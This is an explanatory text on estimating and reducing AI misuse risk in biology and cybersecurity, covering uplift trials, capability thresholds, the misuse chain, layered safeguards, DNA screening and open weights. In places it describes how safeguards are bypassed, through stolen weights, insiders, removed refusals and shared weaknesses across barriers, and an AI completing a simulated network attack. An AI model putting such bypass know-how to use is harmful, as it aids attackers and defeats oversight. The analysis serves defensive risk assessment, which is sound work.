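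The limit should come from the risk model rather than be a round number, because the model shows how large an improvement in one factor has to be before the total risk changes much. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a fivefold increase would have meant about 25 people completing the core sequence with AI instead of four, so the researchers could hardly have missed it. But starting from the internet group's 6.6%, Righetti's threshold of ten extra percentage points is only a 2.5-fold increase. A trial designed to detect only fivefold or larger increases could miss a change that more than doubles the risk in his model.

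Another difficulty is that the experiments use safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on several dimensions to measure how similar they are, then checking whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. Researchers can do this among harmless tasks, but they must still judge how well performance on the nearest harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one. A causal framework can make that judgement easier to inspect. If the real task requires secrecy, improvised equipment or work under stress and the proxy doesn't, the analyst can list each as a separate factor with its own estimate.

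Trials are also slow. METR reports that this one took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost, and METR argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. It proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would also fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and run new trials when the prediction passes a set level. The 2025 results give reason to doubt such a formula, because models were already beating virologists on written tests, and a formula fitted to on-screen experiments would have predicted much more success in the laboratory than anyone found.

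METR's schedule makes sense only for a release that the developer can partly reverse. If a trial reveals a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for weights that people have already downloaded, so the trial would have to happen before the release.

### One skill or the whole chain

Most tests cover a single skill, such as finding a software flaw or answering a question about an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, also tests whether AI can carry out an entire cyberattack. Attacking its simulated company network takes 32 steps in sequence. In April 2026 an AI model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and in May the figure was 6 of 10.

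A test of single skills could have missed most of that change. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing the chain would require a 96.3% success rate at each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. A test of individual steps would show a gain of about two percentage points, even though the success rate on the full chain had doubled. Real steps differ in difficulty and a system can sometimes recover from a mistake, but small gains in reliability at each step still greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain.

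Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a rise from three to six or more would happen by chance about one time in six. The runs are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI can't finish the chain, because one complete run disproves it.

Failure on a chain test is harder to interpret. A model that reliably completes 31 of the 32 steps but always fails the other one scores zero for the whole chain. An attacker who can do that step himself could still use the model for the rest, much as the people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign left most of the work to AI and made a few decisions themselves. A whole-chain test measures what the AI can do alone, so it can support an inability argument about autonomous attacks but not about misuse by a skilled person. To assess misuse, evaluators also need the result for each step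 and an estimate of which failed steps a given attacker could complete.

A simulated network also fixes the target and its defences. Six successes in ten runs don't imply a 60% chance of success against a real company, whose systems may be better protected and whose staff may notice the intruder. Evaluators can vary the defences between runs to see how much they affect the success rate.

In biology, nobody can ethically test the whole chain. Even the laboratory trial split its workflow into separate tasks, and Hong and colleagues caution that their participants never had to join the tasks into one project. Analysts therefore have to combine results for the parts in a risk model, which adds uncertainty.

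### What the capability thresholds claim

Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for further safeguards. Each threshold amounts to a causal claim about an actor, a contribution from AI and a harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI has High and Critical levels in each field it tracks closely. In paraphrase:

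| Threshold | Actor | What the AI contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help | They make or obtain, and use, a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significant help | They produce and use a novel weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
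| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | They can create a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Enables the expert, or does the whole job with laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or a threat that needs no human work |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations | Attackers can operate on a larger scale |
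| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Not specified | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or plans and carries out new attacks, without human help | Even well-protected systems become vulnerable |

The wording implies different kinds of cause. "Significant help" could describe a facilitating factor, such as faster planning for someone who would have succeeded anyway. "Enable" suggests that the actor would have failed without the AI, which makes the AI a component of their route. The automated version of OpenAI's Critical level goes further, because human skill is no longer necessary. An evaluator who measures only time saved has evidence for the first kind of claim but not for the other two.

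All the thresholds describe the model and don't vary with how many people want to attack, how strict suppliers are or how quickly hospitals and network defenders respond. The risk from a model can therefore rise while the model stays below a threshold, for instance because more people decide to attack. The thresholds usually leave out the company's own safeguards too, because a threshold's purpose is to determine which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI also fixes its baseline at the tools available in 2021.

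The lower and higher thresholds concern different factors. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology are about how many people could cause a known kind of harm. CB-2 and the expert version of Critical are about how much worse the harm from capable people could become. A system might help experts explore far more designs, as GovAI expects of AI agents, but be too specialised for a novice to use. Evaluators should therefore test a model against the higher threshold even when it seems to fall short of the lower one.

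Hong and colleagues' trial fits part of the lower thresholds well. Its participants were novices, and blocking AI for the control group comes close to OpenAI's 2021 comparison. But it provides no evidence on obtaining materials or using a weapon, both of which CB-1 includes. Experimental evidence is weakest for the higher thresholds, which cover the worst harms. The trial provides none for these thresholds, since none of its participants were experts. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in novel research is difficult to define and the work could be dangerous.

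Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies test similar promises with incompatible tasks and criteria, so their results can't be compared. Writing out each threshold in full would help. For OpenAI's High level in biology, an evaluator might write: "With safeguards off and the usual tools attached, this model raises the share of novices who complete the laboratory work within three months by at least ten percentage points compared with the tools available in 2021, given a working laboratory and materials." Another company can test that claim, and a critic can see that it covers only novices who already have a laboratory and materials.

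## Using the framework to choose preventive measures

When a model crosses a capability threshold, preventive measures can target either a necessary condition for the harm or a contributing component. Blocking a necessary condition stops every route to the harm. If a measure blocks only a contributing component, attackers may switch to another route.

In the invented fault tree, an attacker must have the skill, get the materials and avoid detection, and 3.3% of attempts succeed. The skill can come from the attacker's own training, a recruited expert or AI. Suppose a developer blocks all AI help and attackers respond by looking harder for an expert. Their chance of finding one might then rise from 5% to 15%.

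| Measure | Factor it acts on | Success if attackers don't switch | Success if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Block all AI help | Contributing component | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Halve the chance of getting materials | Necessary condition | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Block all materials | Necessary condition | 0% | 0% |

Blocking all AI help prevents more attacks than halving access to materials if attackers don't look for help elsewhere, but fewer if they do. A measure that is only half effective can therefore prevent more attacks than a fully effective one if it targets something every attack needs, while the other targets something attackers can replace.

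However, switching usually puts the attacker at some disadvantage. If the extra recruiting lowered the chance of escaping detection from 40% to 30%, the 2.3% in the table would fall to 1.7%. Blocking a replaceable factor is most useful when the alternatives are slow, poor or easy for the police to notice.

An analyst also has to check how much of a necessary condition a measure covers. Every attacker needs materials, but not from any particular supplier, so a licence check at one shop only closes the routes that go through that shop. A law that binds every supplier acts on the necessary condition itself. To close every route in the tree, a set of measures has to remove at least one event from each minimal cut set.

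### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide misuse into steps that they call the misuse chain. Someone acquires the capabilities he needs, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and others respond. Society can intervene at three points:

- **Modify capabilities.** A developer can train a model to be bad at a harmful task, filter its answers or restrict who uses it. Governments can control the chips that run large models, or things other than AI that an attacker needs, such as certain chemicals.
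- **Mitigate harm.** Defenders can limit what the misuse does once it is under way, for example by screening out fraudulent emails.
- **Respond.** Courts can punish the attacker, companies can compensate victims and regulators can change the rules.

An early intervention can also make a later one work better. If a developer keeps records of what its model produced and for whom, an attacker may still get his answer, but the police have a better chance of finding him.

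Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and suggest judging a measure by the product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught / effect on the uses caught)

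Suppose scientists send a biology model a million legitimate requests, each worth $10, and would-be attackers send ten, each with an expected harm of $500,000. The uses are worth $10 million and the misuses cost $5 million, so the value ratio is 0.5. A filter blocks 80% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the scientists', which gives a targetedness ratio of 40. The product is 20, because the filter prevents $4 million of harm and destroys $200,000 of value. (One sentence in the paper defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but the equation and the rest of the argument fit this version.)

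Those figures hold only if every blocked attacker gives up. If 95% of them get equally good help elsewhere, the filter prevents only $200,000 of harm and the product falls to 1. The filter is then no longer worth having, even though it is as accurate as before, because the formula leaves out the cost of building it. The case for a filter therefore depends on both how well it recognises misuse and how many blocked attackers would find equally good help elsewhere.

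Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain, because restricting a capability affects legitimate and harmful uses alike. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the company's own security staff, and the developer often can't tell which. Whoever intervenes later knows more about what the person is doing. Anderljung and Hazell consider restricting a capability more justified when measures at other stages don't work well enough, the harm is large, and the capability can be restricted without much loss of legitimate use.

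Catastrophic misuse usually meets the conditions that the harm is severe and that later measures can't adequately address it. Punishing an attacker, for example, can't undo thousands of deaths. Anderljung and Hazell compare the problem with nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments try to stop others from getting them.

The condition about legitimate use causes most of the difficulty, as two of Anderljung and Hazell's cases show. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery system could list more than 40,000 predicted toxins. A developer could keep such a system on its own servers, block highly toxic results and release them to approved scientists on request, so few users would lose anything. Deceptive emails are much harder to target because they look like ordinary marketing. Even for toxins, Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on AI to matter less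 than checks by companies that make chemicals to order.

### Once a capability has spread

Restrictions on capabilities tend to weaken with time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites the falling cost of training as a reason. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

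An attacker needs only one capable model without working safeguards. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of releasing or losing such a model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With 29 developers, it is 77%, even though each developer's own chance is still 5%.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend **societal adaptation**, which means reducing the harm to expect from a capability while taking as given that it exists and who has it. They compare it with adapting to climate change by building flood defences, as opposed to cutting emissions. Their causal chain runs from an AI system's development and diffusion to its use, an initial harm and a wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three:

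| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Cyberattack on a power grid | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | The supplier's licence check |
| Defence | Initial harm, if the use goes ahead | Finding and repairing software flaws with AI | The sister's call to the police |
| Remedy | Impact, if the initial harm occurs | Backup power for hospitals | Enough hospital beds |

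In the last column, the "use" is the man's attempt to carry out the AI's plan. If the use were instead his request for the plan, the licence check would count as defence. Bernardi and colleagues accept that analysts can divide the same events in several valid ways, and suggest fixing one step and identifying the others from there.

Avoidance can work by denying people what they need to cause harm or by threatening punishment. Denial is the safer choice for preventing catastrophes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that small groups may fear retaliation less than states do, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or, like Aum Shinrikyo's leader, expects the world to end.

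Unlike restricting a model, adaptation does not limit legitimate users, and much of it also works against attackers who don't use AI. But it is slow. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them, and AI changes much faster. Developers can give society more time to adapt by releasing a model in stages. Defenders can also use the newest systems to find and fix software flaws before attackers get equally capable ones. This helps defenders more in fields where a repair takes days than in those where defences take much longer, such as building a new hospital.

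### Bow-tie diagrams and layers of barriers

A **bow-tie diagram** shows both prevention and damage control. The middle of the diagram holds the event the analyst most wants to avoid. She draws the routes that lead to it on the left and the consequences that could follow on the right. She then marks barriers on the left-hand lines to make the event less likely and on the right-hand lines to make it less harmful.

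For the invented attack, the central event is people's exposure to something harmful, with the fault tree on the left and the event tree on the right. With AI help, 3.3% of attempts lead to exposure, and an exposure kills 354 people on average, so each attempt kills about 12 people on average. Better monitoring by health services might raise the chance of noticing an attack early from 70% to 90%.

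| Measure | Chance of exposure | Average deaths if exposed | Expected deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 354 | 11.8 |
| Halve the chance of getting materials | 1.7% | 354 | 5.9 |
| Notice more attacks early | 3.3% | 155 | 5.2 |
| Both | 1.7% | 155 | 2.6 |

Early detection helps however the attacker obtained skill and materials, because every route passes through the middle of the diagram. It is therefore a good choice when an analyst suspects that the fault tree is missing some routes. It can't prevent all harm, though, because some people are exposed before anyone responds.

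A bow-tie usually has several barriers on each line. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), AI developers also generally combine layers of safeguards. Layering is attractive because, if three independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, only 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, get through.

The barriers may share a weakness, however. Suppose something disables all three in 5% of attempts, and they work independently in the other 95%:

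Attempts that get through = 5% + (95% × 0.1%) = about 5.1%

About fifty times as many attempts now succeed. An attacker with a stolen copy of a model, for example, gets past the developer's filters, identity checks and monitoring all at once. An attacker with an accomplice inside the company might do the same.

Testing each barrier separately wouldn't reveal this. Each one would stop 85.5% of attempts, because it works 90% of the time in 95% of cases. Multiplying the three failure rates of 14.5% gives a combined failure rate of 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of about 17. Testers have to attack all the barriers together to find the 5% of cases in which all three fail.

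The shared weakness also changes which barrier to add next:

| Change | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| A fourth barrier that stops 90% but has the same weakness | 5.0% |
| A fourth barrier that stops only 50% but doesn't share the weakness | 2.5% |
| Reduce the shared weakness from 5% of attempts to 1% | 1.1% |

When a single event could disable several barriers, adding a mediocre barrier that would survive it helps far more than adding another good barrier with the same weakness. Stealing an AI model, for example, lets someone bypass the developer's filters but not DNA suppliers' screening. To find these shared weaknesses, an analyst can write under each barrier in the diagram what would disable it, then look for entries that appear more than once.

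### What forecasters expected from safeguards

Nobody has measured how much a set of safeguards would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe, so the best estimates are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and some safeguards would change that chance.

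| Situation | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza case, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The package of safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private and to protect those models against users who try to get past refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both customers and orders. The fall to 0.4% is from the 1.25% in the influenza case, not from the 1.5% that appears just before it in the study's abstract. In the experts' view, the package would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%.

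With these measures in place, AI might still add more than 0.1 points of risk, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The risk in a world with screening and no AI help might therefore be below 0.3%. Isolating AI's effect requires that figure, which the summary doesn't give. The package also combines measures on different factors, so the result can't show how much a government would gain from screening alone.

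The forecasters' record gives reason for caution, because they have underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Most thought that AI wouldn't match the team of virologists until after 2030, but when the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

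After seeing the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their estimates. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their median estimate to 0.7%. This increase was much less than fivefold, as one would expect if skill is only one of several things an attacker needs. The forecasts also covered outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, which safeguards against misuse may do little to prevent.

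### Comparing measures by the factor they act on

| Measure | Factor it acts on | How an attacker might avoid it | Once the model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards, such as refusals and filters | AI help | Use another model or a human expert | Filters no longer apply, and users can remove refusals |
| Vetted access | Who can get AI help | Be an insider, or use another model | No effect |
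| Weight security | Whether other safeguards can be bypassed | Steal the weights with an insider's help | No purpose |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Materials | Find a supplier that doesn't screen, or a source that isn't a supplier | Still works |
| Policing | Number of attempts, escape from detection | Work alone and tell nobody | Still works, but without the developer's records |
| Public health | Deaths after an attack | Little he can do | Still works |

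**Model safeguards and vetted access** both act on a replaceable factor, so their value depends on what else an attacker could use. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites a report on more than 1,100 specialised AI models for biology, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. For a novice who needs coaching, many of these models would be a poor substitute for a general assistant, but they might serve an expert almost as well. Vetting can also fail to exclude qualified attackers. A check of professional credentials would probably have approved the biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

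**Weight security** keeps the other safeguards on the model from failing together, so it remedies the shared weakness in the example with three barriers. It stops no attack by itself. It has to withstand employees as well as outside hackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests limiting who can reach the weights inside a company and requiring two people to act together.

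**Screening of DNA orders** comes closer to a necessary condition. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends starting there because it is near a "material choke point". Screening misses attackers on the insider route, who already have access to materials and never place an order. Its coverage also depends on the law. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that Presidents Biden and Trump both made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. Private buyers without this funding have no equivalent duty, so the Belfer Center recommends universal screening, with customer checks and mandatory reporting of anyone who fails them.

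How well suppliers screen orders also matters. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes research in which AI design tools made screening software less effective, and developers then showed that they could patch it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared how well AI models and human screeners gathered information on customers whose orders had raised concern. The best model had an average pass rate of 89.8%, against 79.7% for people, although the researchers had put more effort into instructing the models. The simulated customers had verifiable research backgrounds, and the score measured the quality of the information gathered, not decisions to refuse orders, so using 89.8% in a risk model as the share of attackers stopped would be a mistake.

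**Policing and public health** work on most routes, and an attacker can't bypass them by switching AI models. Policing can also reduce the number of attempts, an effect that the calculations that assume a fixed attacker leave out. It is less effective against someone who tells nobody about their plans.

Some popular measures don't block any risk factor directly. In 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70 to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Both work indirectly, by helping others learn which routes attackers are using. An analyst should therefore record them as causes of better safeguards or faster policing, and ask who would act on the reports.

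### What public weights take off the list

Releasing the weights takes away most of the measures a developer controls (see the last column of the table). The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advises developers to consider offering a model through their own service before making it downloadable.

A few protections can be built into a model's weights, so that they remain when the weights are copied. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove what a model has learned from it, or train the model so that further fine-tuning is less likely to strip its safeguards. It is uncertain how long these protections would hold against a determined team with as much time as it likes. Sites that host models can also take down versions that people have altered for misuse, which makes them harder to find but doesn't delete existing copies.

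Suppliers, police and hospitals then have to do the rest of the work. Releasing the same model can therefore be acceptable in a world with good DNA screening and reckless in one without it. Holding back the weights also gives up some benefits of openness. Bernardi and colleagues say these include innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power, and they see adaptation as a way to keep more of them.

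The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to protect a model against theft only until anyone can download its weights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. It also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model that is already downloadable. This second exemption is sound if the model is less capable at every relevant skill, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. But a specialised model could be weaker in general and still better at one dangerous task, so a developer should compare the models on the capabilities in its own risk scenarios before relying on the exemption.

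### What guidance and codes ask of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its guidance, AI 800-1, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a second public draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed in March 2025 and lists no final version. The EU Code is also voluntary, but it offers a way to comply with binding obligations in the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce those obligations from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

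| Step | NIST's AI 800-1 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Name the actor, the chain of tasks, what the model adds to each task, and the harm | Develop scenarios for each systemic risk |
| Analysis | Estimate likelihood and impact, allowing for tools attackers already have | Combine outside information, tests, a risk model, an estimate and monitoring |
| Measures | Match safeguards to capabilities, with evidence that they are adequate | State in advance which safeguards each level of risk requires |
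| Decision | Change or delay the release if the remaining risk is too high | Compare the risk with set criteria, then decide whether to proceed |
| Disclosure | Publish regular reports | Report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market |

A developer could fill in much of this from a causal framework. NIST's scenario is an attack chain with an extra column for the model's contribution. In the invented case, the entries in that column would be "large" for planning, "small" for handling and "none" for the supplier's check. A plain chain doesn't show alternatives, but NIST partly makes up for this by asking what other tools the attacker has. It also concedes that existing controls on physical materials "may be substantially more determinative of real-world risks" than the model.

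Under the EU Code's stricter process, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment from the beginning, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. Revisiting the scenarios matters when attackers adapt, because a new safeguard may make a previously unused route the easiest one left. A developer that only repeated its tests of the model would miss this change.

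NIST advises a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the level a developer will accept, with a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. In the example with three barriers, a developer that had tested each barrier separately would need a margin of about 17 times to cover the error in its risk estimate.

Both documents are mainly for developers, but NIST also encourages developers to work with scientists on better screening of DNA orders. A developer who finds that better screening would prevent more harm than another filter can share that finding, help pay for the work, or wait to release the weights until DNA suppliers are ready.
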